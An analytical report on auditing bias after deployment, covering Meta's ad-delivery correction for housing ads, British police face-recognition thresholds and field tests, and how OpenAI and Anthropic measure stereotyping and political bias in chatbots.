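The VRS reduced racial variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs used to test it, and to below 5% in 15 of them. The share of Black recipients for the hair-product advertisement fell from 60–65% to about 43–44%. There was much less to correct for sex, where the variance was already below 5% without the VRS in 15 of 18 pairs. This supports the suspicion that the targets for sex are fairly easy to meet.

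The baseline is the weak point. The researchers had no access to Meta's eligible ratios, so they used the average delivery ratio of the advertisements that had the VRS on. Those advertisements are bound to look fairly balanced when measured against their own average. But the researchers also estimated that 43% of the voters on their lists whom Meta had matched to real accounts were Black. This is close to the baseline's 42%, which makes the result much more convincing.

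It also shows that the VRS uses the racial mix of the matched audience as its standard of fairness. The researchers uploaded lists that were half Black and half white, but Meta matched more of the white voters to accounts, and the VRS kept delivery close to that uneven mix. An advertiser who wants to reach racial groups in a community equally might not do so with the VRS on.

Turning on the VRS reduced reach, the number of different people who saw the advertisement, by 9.82% on average and raised the cost per person reached by 12.02%. The second figure mostly follows from the first, since spending a fixed $20 on 10% fewer people raises the cost of each by about 11%. Advertisers receive no report of the adjustments, so they can't tell how much of their bill comes from the VRS.

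In October 2023 Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to employment and credit advertisements in the United States. To test this, Imana and colleagues declared the hair-product advertisement as employment or credit instead of housing. Its audience was still 55–60% Black, close to the result without the VRS, and the variance stayed above 10%. They tried only one advertisement on three audiences, so the result may not hold for others. The settlement's targets never covered employment or credit, and Meta may apply looser limits to those categories.

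### Objections to the measure

Imana and colleagues also object that the settlement bases variance on impressions, and they recommend counting the people reached instead. If the eligible audience is evenly split between men and women, an advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. Meta explains in its paper that it targeted impressions because the fairness requirements for housing advertisements were defined that way. Changing the measure would therefore have required changing the settlement.

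Coverage also gives every advertisement equal weight, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. A company could meet the target with small campaigns and leave the largest ones skewed. To estimate the possible effect, the researchers examined about 33,000 political advertisements on Meta's platforms, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. The racial target at the 10% limit allows 19% of advertisements to exceed the limit. If those were the largest 19%, they would account for 79% of all impressions, compared with about 19% if they were chosen at random.

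There is no evidence that Meta did this, and spending on housing may be less concentrated than spending on politics. But Guidehouse's data included the number of impressions for every advertisement, so it could easily have settled the question by reporting coverage separately for campaigns of different sizes.

Their remaining objection is to levelling down, which makes groups equal by treating the better-served group worse without helping the other.

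| | Impressions for men | Impressions for women | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 600 | 400 | 10% |
| Levelled down | 400 | 400 | 0% |
| Levelled up | 600 | 600 | 0% |

Both corrections satisfy the settlement, but levelling down takes 200 chances to see a home away from men without giving women any more. In the hair-product tests, both groups saw less of the advertisement in four of six comparisons. The corrected model in Narla's lending data had the same fault.

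In the hair-product result, the VRS was moving a shampoo advertisement away from Black women, which harms nobody's access to housing. But the system corrects skew in either direction, so it would also move a housing advertisement away from Black users if they were seeing more than their eligible share of it. Whether that is fair depends on how many other housing advertisements they see, which variance doesn't measure because it is calculated for one advertisement at a time.

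To find out whether the smaller audiences were avoidable, the researchers ran another 36 comparisons. They divided the $20 equally among separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with those of one VRS campaign. In the large majority of comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in each group. An equal split doesn't guarantee equal impressions, but the experiment shows that delivery can be made fairer without reaching fewer people.

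Most housing advertisers couldn't split their budgets by demographic group themselves. Advertising platforms don't let US advertisers target housing, credit or employment ads that way, according to *Into the Unknown* (2026), a paper on splitting budgets when demographic data are missing. Meta could split the budgets for them using its estimates of race, but it would then be choosing audiences explicitly by protected characteristics, which is close to what the government had sued it for.

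### After the court's supervision

The latest public evidence on whether Meta met its targets is now two years old. The Justice Department's case page lists five reports by Guidehouse. The fifth, dated 30 October 2024 and updated that December, covers May to August 2024. The settlement required further reports every four months, but no later one appears to be public. Austin's page, where Meta promised to post the reports as they came out, has no update after December 2023.

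Court oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the court record, last updated in November 2025, lists no filing after January 2023, so there is no sign that either side had taken a dispute to court or ended the agreement early. *Into the Unknown*, from May 2026, still describes the VRS as operating. It is not publicly known whether Meta kept the VRS running after the deadline, or at what setting.

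The settlement limited new federal lawsuits over the same allegations during its term. If the skew returned, the government could presumably bring a new case, but it would need evidence and no longer has a reviewer to supply it. The paired-advertisement audit still doesn't require Meta's cooperation. The 72 advertisements in the main experiment had a combined budget of $1,440, and repeating the experiment would show whether declaring an advertisement as housing still changes who sees it.

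## British police face recognition, tested while in use

British police forces adjust their face-recognition software by hand, mainly by moving the decision threshold, whereas Meta's system changes its bids automatically when it measures a gap. Independent tests found racial differences in two systems that the police were already using, a national search of custody photographs and a set of street cameras in Essex.

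### How a search of the Police National Database works

An officer can search the Police National Database with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop's security camera. The software compares this probe image with about 19 million custody photographs, gives each a similarity score and returns the closest matches as a candidate list. A trained operator compares the faces by eye and passes any convincing match to an investigator. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, and investigators must find other evidence before they act on a match.

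The threshold is the lowest score that puts a photograph on the list. Without one, every search returns candidates, even if the suspect has never been in custody. A higher threshold leaves more lists empty, which protects innocent people but also hides some correct matches.

Police forces have had the face search since 2014 (the Home Office says 2013), and the software changed in 2021. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Home Office tests in 2022 showed seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men and different results across racial groups. Officials therefore had signs of bias about two years before they had a thorough test.

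### False matches by race and sex

Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, ran a thorough test, described in its report *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory took photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and searched for them in a database of about 180,000 images, almost all real custody photographs.

In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer, so the software should have found it. In 3,914 searches, the database contained no other photograph of the volunteer, so anyone the software returned was a false match. The false positive identification rate is the share of these 3,914 searches that returned at least one person.

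With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The table shows the effect of adding one.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, white | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0% |
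| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 0.80, nearly all the false matches for Black volunteers came from searches for women, so a comparison by race alone would have hidden the difference between Black women and Black men. The 9.9% rate for Black women is based on 60 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 15%. Press reports that the software wrongly matches Black women almost 100 times as often as white women are less reliable, because they divide 9.9% by a rate for white women of 0.1%, which has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. The gap is certainly real, but the true ratio could be very different.

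At a threshold of 0.90 the false matches disappeared, and with them the gap that harms innocent people, but a smaller gap appeared in correct matches. The software found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white ones and 87% of Black ones, which made the police somewhat less likely to find a Black suspect than a white one.

A false match puts people whose photographs are in the database at risk, since one of them may become a suspect. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image, so the mix of false candidates also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated this mix for searches that follow the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. The next table compares its estimates at a threshold of 0.70 with each group's share of the arrests it used.

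| Group | Share of arrests | Share of false top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Black women's share of the false candidates is about nine times their share of arrests, while white men's share of the false candidates is less than half their share of arrests.

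The real database is about a hundred times larger than the one used in the test, so each search has more chances to find a lookalike, and false matches must be more common at any given threshold. The laboratory used equal numbers of white, Asian and Black faces. If the real database reflects who is arrested, it is mostly white, which gives white suspects more lookalikes than they had in the test, so the relative gap between groups is probably smaller in practice than in these tables. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike many stills from security cameras.

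### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered them to use a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month. According to council documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the higher threshold cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%.

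Neither the council nor the Home Office would tell the journalists which threshold is now in use. But the Home Office says that, at the police's setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's tests, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the racial gaps were large.

The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't measure how many useful leads the police lost. Suppose that out of 100 searches, 56 returned a possible match before the change and 14 did after it, and that all 14 included the right person. If only 16 of the original 56 included the right person, the higher threshold removed 40 useless lists and two correct matches. If 40 of them did, it removed 26 correct matches. Both cases fit the published figures, but the higher threshold is much easier to justify in the first. Forces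 could have estimated the loss by following up a sample of searches from before the change, but neither side has published such a count.

Police argue that a missed match can leave a dangerous person free, while an operator should catch a false one. The council's lead for the database said the decision "was not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public, according to DESIblitz. The council also reissued its training and guidance. The Home Office also relies on trained staff, who review every result before anyone acts on it.

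Critics reply that the police kept a known bias for convenience. Pete Fussey, who used to review the London police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. False matches also waste investigators' time. The elected commissioners who oversee police forces objected too. Their association, the APCC (2025), attributed the absence of known harm more to luck than to good design.

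There were also more options than the argument suggests. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.85 removed nearly all the false matches, and the software still found 97% of the people it should have, though it would probably do worse on poor images. A newer version of the software might also have helped. The database runs a 2020 release that the manufacturer, Cognitec, has since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

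### Who knew, and when

The public learned about the bias more than a year after police chiefs did. Hanson (2025), in *Biometrics*, a Home Office minister's answer to a parliamentary question, gives most of the dates:

- The laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office between March and October 2024.
- Ministers heard of the bias in October 2024.
- The Home Office received the final report in April 2025 and published an updated version that December.

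The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only in the week or so before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the office earlier, although it met regularly with the Home Office and the police. Hanson confirmed in the answer that the Home Office had briefed the regulator before publication, but didn't explain the delay.

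The police had earlier been late to disclose the launch of the face search itself. The official who oversaw their use of DNA and fingerprints had asked them to keep him informed, but he found out five days after the search went live, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*.

The delay mattered because the reversal was a judgement about how much harm was acceptable, made by the people who wanted the leads. A regulator who knew of the reversal in October 2024 could at least have asked for evidence that the human checks worked.

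### Whether the human checks worked

By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches. The lack of reports is weak evidence because it depends on forces recognising and reporting their own mistakes. Nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match.

Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, describe a software engineer from Southampton whom police arrested for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. The software had confused him with another man of south Asian heritage, and police held him for almost 10 hours. The case shows that a false match can get past the human checks, though one arrest cannot establish that biased error rates were to blame.

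The government asked the police inspectorate to look into whether the bias had affected people, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The inspectorate published its report in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, and some acted without enough corroboration. It also reports that officers relied too heavily on the results in a small number of cases, but it gives no count of people harmed.

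The police had justified the lower threshold by pointing to these checks, so the inspectors' findings seriously weaken their case. Even with a perfect procedure, operators would have trouble spotting some false matches, because the software picks out faces that look alike and so leaves them the hardest comparisons. The hiring experiment described earlier also suggests that people tend to go along with biased advice.

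### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, from the company Idemia, for a new national matching service. This time the laboratory tested the software before release. The Home Office's *Summary* of that test (2025) reports that the algorithm can run with high accuracy at settings where performance does not vary significantly between groups. This is a weaker claim than showing that any gap is below an agreed limit, as it was in the acceptance test for the hardship tool.

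It is unclear whether the new algorithm is in service. The Home Office expected to test it in operation early in 2026 and to start using it that year. But in November the inspectors still described an algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that the searches they examined used the old one.

The Home Office promises to monitor how well and how fairly the new service works. Its summary doesn't specify a measure, a schedule or how large a gap would require a response, and it leaves changes to the settings to the police "as a matter of operational policy". Under the same arrangement in 2024, the police removed a correction within a month. This may change, because the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced an independent watchdog on 4 November.

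### What Essex Police accepted from its supplier

In live face recognition, cameras on a police van scan the faces of passers-by and compare them with a watchlist. The Essex watchlist has about 2,000 people on it, some wanted by police or the courts and others missing or at risk. If a face's match score exceeds the threshold, officers get an alert and may stop the person. Essex Police began using the system in August 2024, with software from Corsight.

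Public bodies in Britain have a legal duty to consider how their decisions affect different groups, so the force asked for evidence about bias before it bought the software. According to the force's *Equality impact assessment* (Ashby, Housego and Jennings, 2026), Corsight supplied two sets of American test results from 2022. In one, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology measured how often the software wrongly judged two photographs to show the same person.

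| Group | False matches per 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|
| White men | 1.0 |
| Black men | 0.7 |
| White women | 0.5 |
| Black women | 1.1 |

The assessment subtracts the lowest rate from the highest and reports a "bias differential" of 0.0006, the smallest of any algorithm in the test. The disparity looks larger as a ratio, since the software wrongly matched Black women more than twice as often as white women.

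The figures are also a poor guide to how the software would perform on a street, where it compares each face with the whole watchlist. With 2,000 people on the list and one false match per 1,000 independent comparisons, about 86% of passers-by who weren't on it would set off an alert. The police must therefore use a much stricter threshold, at which the gap between groups could be larger or smaller. False match rates also don't show which people on the watchlist the cameras miss. The second American test did measure correct identifications, and the software scored above 99% for every skin tone.

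Computer Weekly reported that the force was relying on tests of "a completely different algorithm" and had not tested the software itself before using it. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) made the same accusation. The assessment records a two-day acceptance test in July 2024 with officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. It found no false positives at a threshold of 45 on a scale of 100, and the force then chose 55 to be safer. But the test could not find a racial gap, because the assessment doesn't give the number of officers or compare groups, and the listed criteria cover such things as lighting, alerts and performance under load, but not bias.

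### The field test in Chelmsford

Live use of the cameras has the selective labels problem because nobody records the wanted people who walk past unnoticed. A test with volunteers avoids this because the testers know who the volunteers are and can count the ones the system misses.

In February 2025, researchers from the University of Cambridge had 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford during a real deployment. The cameras correctly identified about half of the participants on a watchlist, according to Wilding and Booth in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. They identified men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than others. *Algorithm bias halts Essex Police facial recognition trial* (2026) reports that the rate for Black participants was 27% higher than for all other ethnic groups combined. The force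 describes the difference as about 10 more correct identifications per 100 Black participants than per 100 white participants. These figures are compatible, because 27% of a rate just under one half is about 13 percentage points.

The sample was too small to measure such a gap precisely. About a quarter of the participants were Black. Even if all 188 people had been on the watchlist and each had walked past once, the margin of error on the gap would have been about 16 points. Repeated walks by the same people narrow that margin, but less than adding new people would, because the software will probably miss a face again if it has missed it once.

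False alerts were rare, but four of the six people the system misidentified were Black. The Cambridge team thought this was unlikely to be chance alone. If every participant were equally likely to be misidentified, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. But the force reported no disparity in incorrect identifications in its assessment. The assessment covers results at the threshold of 55, so some of the six errors may have occurred at lower settings, which would explain the difference.

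### A laboratory test with a different verdict

The National Physical Laboratory also tested the Essex software, using recordings of its volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff in 2022. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives a correct identification rate of 89% at a threshold of 55. The test conditions probably explain much of the difference from the Chelmsford result. The days were bright, the testers asked volunteers not to look down at their phones, and the watchlist photographs were taken on the same day as the walk.

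The software identified 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, the highest and lowest rates of six groups. Essex's other study found a racial gap, but the laboratory found no statistically significant differences among the six groups and called the system equitable at this threshold.

They disagree less than that suggests, since both found that the software was best at recognising Black men. In the laboratory's data, the difference between Black and white men is 7.8 points, give or take about 5, so a comparison of just those two groups would have been statistically significant. But that comparison overstates the evidence, because it selects the two most extreme groups after seeing the results. More Black volunteers had also attended on the day when the cameras worked best, which accounts for part of the gap. Still, the lack of a significant result is no reason to disregard what happened in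 Chelmsford.

The county's data ethics committee gave similar advice. It told the force not to ignore either study and to ask both teams together why their results differed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025).

### Whether finding more Black suspects is unfair

A higher rate of correct identifications for one group can be a bias because it leads to unequal enforcement of the law. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that of two offenders who pass the same cameras, the Black one is more likely to be identified. If 100 wanted Black people and 100 wanted white people walked past, about 10 more of the Black people would face arrest, although all 200 were equally liable to it.

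Watchlists also include missing people, so if the cameras are worse at recognising white faces, they are less likely to find a white child who has run away.

Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) counters that the higher rate does not put innocent Black people at risk, because everyone on the watchlist is there for a lawful reason. False alerts have been the main national concern, and the force argues that neither study found them excessive or disproportionate. The laboratory also considers false alerts the more serious harm, since they can lead an officer to stop someone who has done nothing. The force examined its past deployments and found no disparity in alerts, interventions or arrests.

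That last argument is the weakest, because records of alerts leave out everyone the cameras missed. The force also doesn't routinely record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists. If a third of its alerts concerned Black people, the force could not tell whether the cause was the software, the watchlist or the crowd.

The rest of the defence is sound, but it shows only that innocent people face little danger. It doesn't address unequal enforcement. A sensible remedy would be to recognise everyone else better, since missing more Black suspects would narrow the gap only by making the system worse.

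Moving the threshold is a poor way to do this. When the laboratory lowered it from 55 to 45, the gap between Black and white men shrank from 8 points to 5. But with a watchlist of 180,000 people, false alerts rose to 3.5% of passes by Black volunteers, compared with 0.1% for white volunteers. A list of Essex's size would produce about a hundredth as many false alerts, but the difference between groups would remain. The Cambridge team thought the force could safely lower the threshold. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, advised against going below 50 except in exceptional circumstances and saw little benefit in lowering it to 51. The force kept it at 55.

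### The pause and the return of the cameras

Essex Police paused its use of the cameras on 26 August 2025 and has given two reasons. In its assessment, the force first attributed the pause to three false alerts in nine days. One came from a tiny image that the system should have rejected, and another involved a photograph of a missing child. Later in the same document, and in its public explanation, the force attributed the pause to the Cambridge results. Both may have contributed, but the cameras had stayed in use for about six months after the field test.

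The public heard about the pause almost seven months later, when the ICO mentioned it in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The force published both studies the same month.

During the pause, Corsight changed the software to address the false alerts. The cameras now need a larger image of a face before they attempt a match, and the system rejects small watchlist photographs. On the racial gap, the force cites the company's assurance that it has reduced the disparity and is working on more improvements. The force mentions no new field test to confirm this, so it has again relied on its supplier's assurance about bias.

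The force told Wilding and Booth that it had also "sought further academic assessment". This seems to refer to the laboratory's study and Taylor's advice on how to read it. Fussey's separate review of ethics, human rights and governance still had no date in February 2026.

Essex Police resumed using the cameras in April. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports 22 deployments since then, with 353,000 faces scanned, 173 alerts and no false matches. The absence of false matches is weak evidence of the update's effect, because the system had produced only four false alerts in about 2.6 million faces before the pause. At that rate, there would be a 58% chance of no false alerts in 353,000 faces.

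The system now raises a correct alert for about one face in 2,000, up from about one in 7,400, a more striking change that the article doesn't discuss. The new software may recognise more people, or the force may be choosing its watchlists and locations differently. If the software is the reason, the gap between groups could also have widened or narrowed.

Essex now reviews its alerts and their outcomes every quarter by age, sex and ethnicity. That may reveal a group with many false alerts, but it will miss what the force's earlier analysis missed. The ethics committee recommended a plan for regularly testing the algorithm. Having volunteers walk past the vans again, ideally several times as many as in 2025, would show whether the update worked.

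## Checking ChatGPT for bias in real conversations

Mistakes are harder to identify in a chatbot's answers than in police face recognition. If a police camera matches a passer-by to the wrong photograph, an officer can find the mistake by checking who the person is. But people ask ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for cover letters, bedtime stories and advice about their landlords, and none of these has a single correct answer.

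Chat systems therefore lack most of what is needed to monitor for bias. Their output is open text, so there are no flags or matches to count until someone decides what a biased answer looks like. The operator also rarely knows which group a user belongs to or what happens after the user gets an answer. If someone misses out on an interview because ChatGPT wrote a weak cover letter, neither the applicant nor OpenAI is likely to learn that the letter was the reason.

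The model may also be out of date before anyone finishes studying it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) appeared on 5 May, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with GPT-5.6 in between.

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that nobody can set a sensible pass mark for a system whose uses its developers did not foresee. The welfare agency could choose a five-point limit because it knew the consequences of a missed application. For general-purpose systems, the paper recommends gathering and disclosing information that people can use once the context of use is clear.

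### Replaying requests under another name

OpenAI published the best-known attempt to gather such information in October 2024. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, studied whether ChatGPT treats its own users differently. Most research on fairness concerns institutions that use AI to judge other people, such as job applicants. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), the company's summary of the study, the method works roughly like this:

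1. The researchers start with requests that real users sent.
2. ChatGPT answers each request under different names, such as John and Amanda, with everything else unchanged.
3. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, compares the answers without knowing which name produced which. It rates whether the difference reflects a harmful stereotype.
4. GPT-4o reports patterns across a large number of chats. The researchers see the patterns but not the private chats.
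5. People and GPT-4o both rate a set of public chats, so that the researchers can check whether they agree.

This test, like the welfare agency's paired applications, works without the user's real group or a ground-truth label. But it uses requests that users wrote, while the agency's testers had to invent their applications.

Chatbots often give different answers to the same request, so some differences between John's answer and Amanda's are due to chance. Suppose users ask for ideas for a weekend job. In 100,000 pairs of answers, 600 suggest repairs to John and babysitting to Amanda, and 500 do the reverse. Subtracting 500 from 600 leaves 100 pairs, or 0.1%, that chance doesn't explain. With only 10,000 pairs, the expected counts would be 60 and 50, a difference that chance could easily produce. OpenAI therefore looked at millions of requests, far more than people could read even if privacy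 allowed it.

### What a rate of 0.1% means

The study covered six models and 66 tasks in nine domains, using names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. OpenAI found no difference between groups in the overall quality of the answers, including their accuracy. In about 0.1% of cases, names led to differences that GPT-4o rated as harmful stereotypes.

The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had the highest rates of stereotypes. Older models reached about 1% in some domains, while newer ones stayed below 1% on every task. Long, open-ended answers were the most likely to contain a stereotype, and "Write a story" had the highest rate of the prompts tested.

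Across a million conversations in which ChatGPT knows the user's name, a rate of 0.1% would mean about 1,000 stereotyped answers, and a rate of 1% would mean about 10,000. Someone who made 1,000 requests in a year, each with a 0.1% risk, would have about a 63% chance of receiving at least one stereotyped answer. They would probably not recognise it, because they see only their own answers.

OpenAI also reports that less than 1% of the differences linked to names reflected a harmful stereotype. If harmful differences occurred in 0.1% of cases, names must have made some difference in more than 10% of cases. Most of these differences seem to have been minor, such as changes in tone or amount of detail. Others are a matter of taste. For example, users with female-sounding names more often got stories with female protagonists.

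The average also doesn't measure how serious each case is. A stereotyped fairy tale does far less damage than six weeks without a hardship payment. But people use the same chatbot to write CVs, where a small difference in tone could matter more.

### How far to trust the judge

GPT-4o's ratings on gender matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time, but agreement is a weak measure when what is being rated is rare. If people saw a harmful stereotype in five of 100 pairs, a judge that never reported one would still agree with them 95% of the time. The share of the stereotypes people noticed that GPT-4o also caught would be a more useful measure.

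The human check was less favourable for race. Agreement was lower, and GPT-4o also found fewer harmful racial stereotypes than gender ones. One explanation is that ChatGPT stereotypes people less by race. Another is that GPT-4o is worse at noticing when it does. A simple formula shows why the rates alone can't settle this:

measured rate = true rate × share of stereotypes the judge catches + false alarms

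Suppose the true rate of stereotypes is 0.2% for both race and gender, and there are no false alarms. If the judge catches 90% of gender stereotypes and 45% of racial ones, the measured rates would be 0.18% for gender and 0.09% for race. Racial stereotypes would appear half as common as gender stereotypes, although their true rates are equal.

A judge model from the same company may share the bias it is meant to detect. GPT-4o rated answers from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and if both models reproduce the same assumption about women, GPT-4o will probably not flag it. The human ratings are the main protection against this, and they are strongest for gender. OpenAI acknowledges that it needs a better definition of a harmful stereotype and a more accurate judge.

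The people who checked the judge also saw only public chats and not private ones, which may well include more delicate subjects. Protecting users' privacy therefore prevents people from checking the judge directly on the conversations that matter most.

### What a change of name can't reveal

Many users never give ChatGPT their name, but it can infer things about them from other clues, such as a mention of a mosque, a wheelchair or a grandchild, or a dialect from Lagos or Glasgow. As with ISTQB's altered loan applications, these clues stay the same when the test changes the name from Emily to Lakisha. The test therefore measures how the model responds to the name, not whether Black users get worse help overall.

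The method also can't detect bias that arises because different groups make different requests. If ChatGPT gave poor advice about visa forms, immigrants would suffer most, but the test would find no bias because John and Amanda would get equally poor answers. The study was limited to text, mostly in English, and to common American names that suggest a man or a woman.

Long conversations are harder still to replay. Suppose a user asks for career advice, reads the answer and writes, "The second one sounds good, tell me more." If a tester changes the user's name and the second suggestion becomes a different job, the user's next message no longer means the same thing. The tester could have another model play the user from that point, but the rest of the conversation would be simulated.

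ChatGPT can also remember a name between conversations, unless the user turns memory off. Other remembered details may affect its answers too, and they could build up over months. Small differences in each answer might then lead two people to quite different plans. Comparing single answers would miss this cumulative effect, even if every rating were correct.

### Measuring political bias

A year later, OpenAI published a separate study of political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 written prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

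- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's political slant;
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering just one side of an issue;
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

The older model o3 had the highest average bias score, 0.138, and GPT-4o scored 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than the older ones. Answers to neutral and mildly slanted questions showed little or no bias, and most of the bias appeared in answers to charged questions. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

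The last result is hard to interpret because the five prompts on a topic are not versions of the same question. On family values, for example, the neutral prompt is about whether young mothers are happy, while the charged liberal one contains an accusation that conservatives are stripping women of rights. A difference in scores could come from the subject, the strength of the language or the political slant.

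The improvement in GPT-5 calls for similar caution because GPT-5 thinking did the grading. OpenAI checked the grader against reference answers, but OpenAI wrote those answers to illustrate its own standard of objectivity. A bias that the standard overlooks would not show up in the scores.

OpenAI then applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. Most people are not asking about politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in 100 were about politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. The overall rate would also rise before an election, when more people ask about candidates, even if the model stayed the same.

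The estimate also depends on the sample size and the score at which an answer counts as biased, neither of which OpenAI published. Even if the grader found no biased answers, it would need to check about 30,000 answers to put the rate below 0.01% with 95% confidence. The reference answers themselves scored above zero, so OpenAI must have ignored some low scores. A high cut-off would leave out mildly slanted answers, which are probably the most common type of biased answer.

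False alarms can't be a large part of the problem, and the greater risk is that the grader missed biased answers. If it had wrongly flagged just one clean answer in 1,000, the reported rate would have been about 0.1%, ten times the published limit.

### What the 2026 system cards measure

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. OpenAI promised in 2024 to make the name test part of its standard evaluations, and it has kept that promise. Its system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 both have a section on first-person fairness.

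OpenAI has since changed the test. For GPT-5.6, it uses just over 600 prompts, chosen because GPT-4o-mini often gave biased answers to them. The user gives a typically male or female name, the model greets them, and the user then asks for something, such as a fairy tale. GPT-4o rates the answers. OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times as hard as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the bias in normal use.

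Testing with hard prompts takes far fewer cases. The formula used for the welfare agency's acceptance test gives about 23,500 cases per model to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from 0.2%, but about 2,300 to distinguish 1% from 2%. Even so, 600 prompts would be too few to detect a doubling unless OpenAI ran each one several times.

The division by ten is the weak point, because it assumes that the prompts are as much harder than usual work for GPT-5.6 as they were for GPT-4o-mini. Suppose a new model gives stereotyped answers to 2% of the prompts, which OpenAI would report as 0.2%. If those prompts were only three times as hard for the new model as its usual work, the true rate would be about 0.7%. This could easily happen, because the prompts that produced stereotyped answers from GPT-4o-mini may not be the ones that produce them from its successors. Using GPT-4o as the judge each time makes results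 easier to compare between models, but any stereotype it misses will go unreported in every card.

OpenAI could probably measure bias in real conversations before each release. For the GPT-5.5 system card, it used de-identified conversations to estimate how often the model would produce content that OpenAI's rules forbid.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported on political bias for each model since February 2025. It sends the model two versions of a request, one from each side of an issue, and checks whether the answers are equally helpful. One of Anthropic's 2026 system cards covers political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. The benchmark consists of questions about short scenes involving people from different groups. Many of the scenes don't contain the answer, so a model that names one of the people anyway may be relying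 on a stereotype.

The table shows which of these measurements use real conversations.

| Measurement | Source of the prompts | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, name test, 2024 | Real requests, replayed under other names | GPT-4o, compared with people on public chats |
| OpenAI, political bias scores, 2025 | About 500 test prompts | GPT-5 thinking |
| OpenAI, political bias in use, 2025 | A sample of real traffic | The same method |
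| OpenAI, name test for GPT-5.6, 2026 | Over 600 hard test prompts, result divided by ten | GPT-4o |
| Anthropic, political even-handedness | Pairs of test prompts | Claude |

The name test began as a measurement of real use and became a test on fixed prompts. It is still useful for comparing models before release, but it is no longer post-deployment monitoring, and a fixed set of prompts can't show changes in how people use ChatGPT.

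### Testing chatbots from outside

An outsider can't repeat OpenAI's measurements on private conversations. But anyone can send a chatbot two versions of a request, much as Twitter's users uploaded pairs of faces. Anthropic did this to its competitors in November 2025, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics, according to AINews' *Anthropic releases new evaluation showing Claude's political even-handedness*. The tasks included essays, analysis and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the answers, including its own. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the results:

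| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | 34% |
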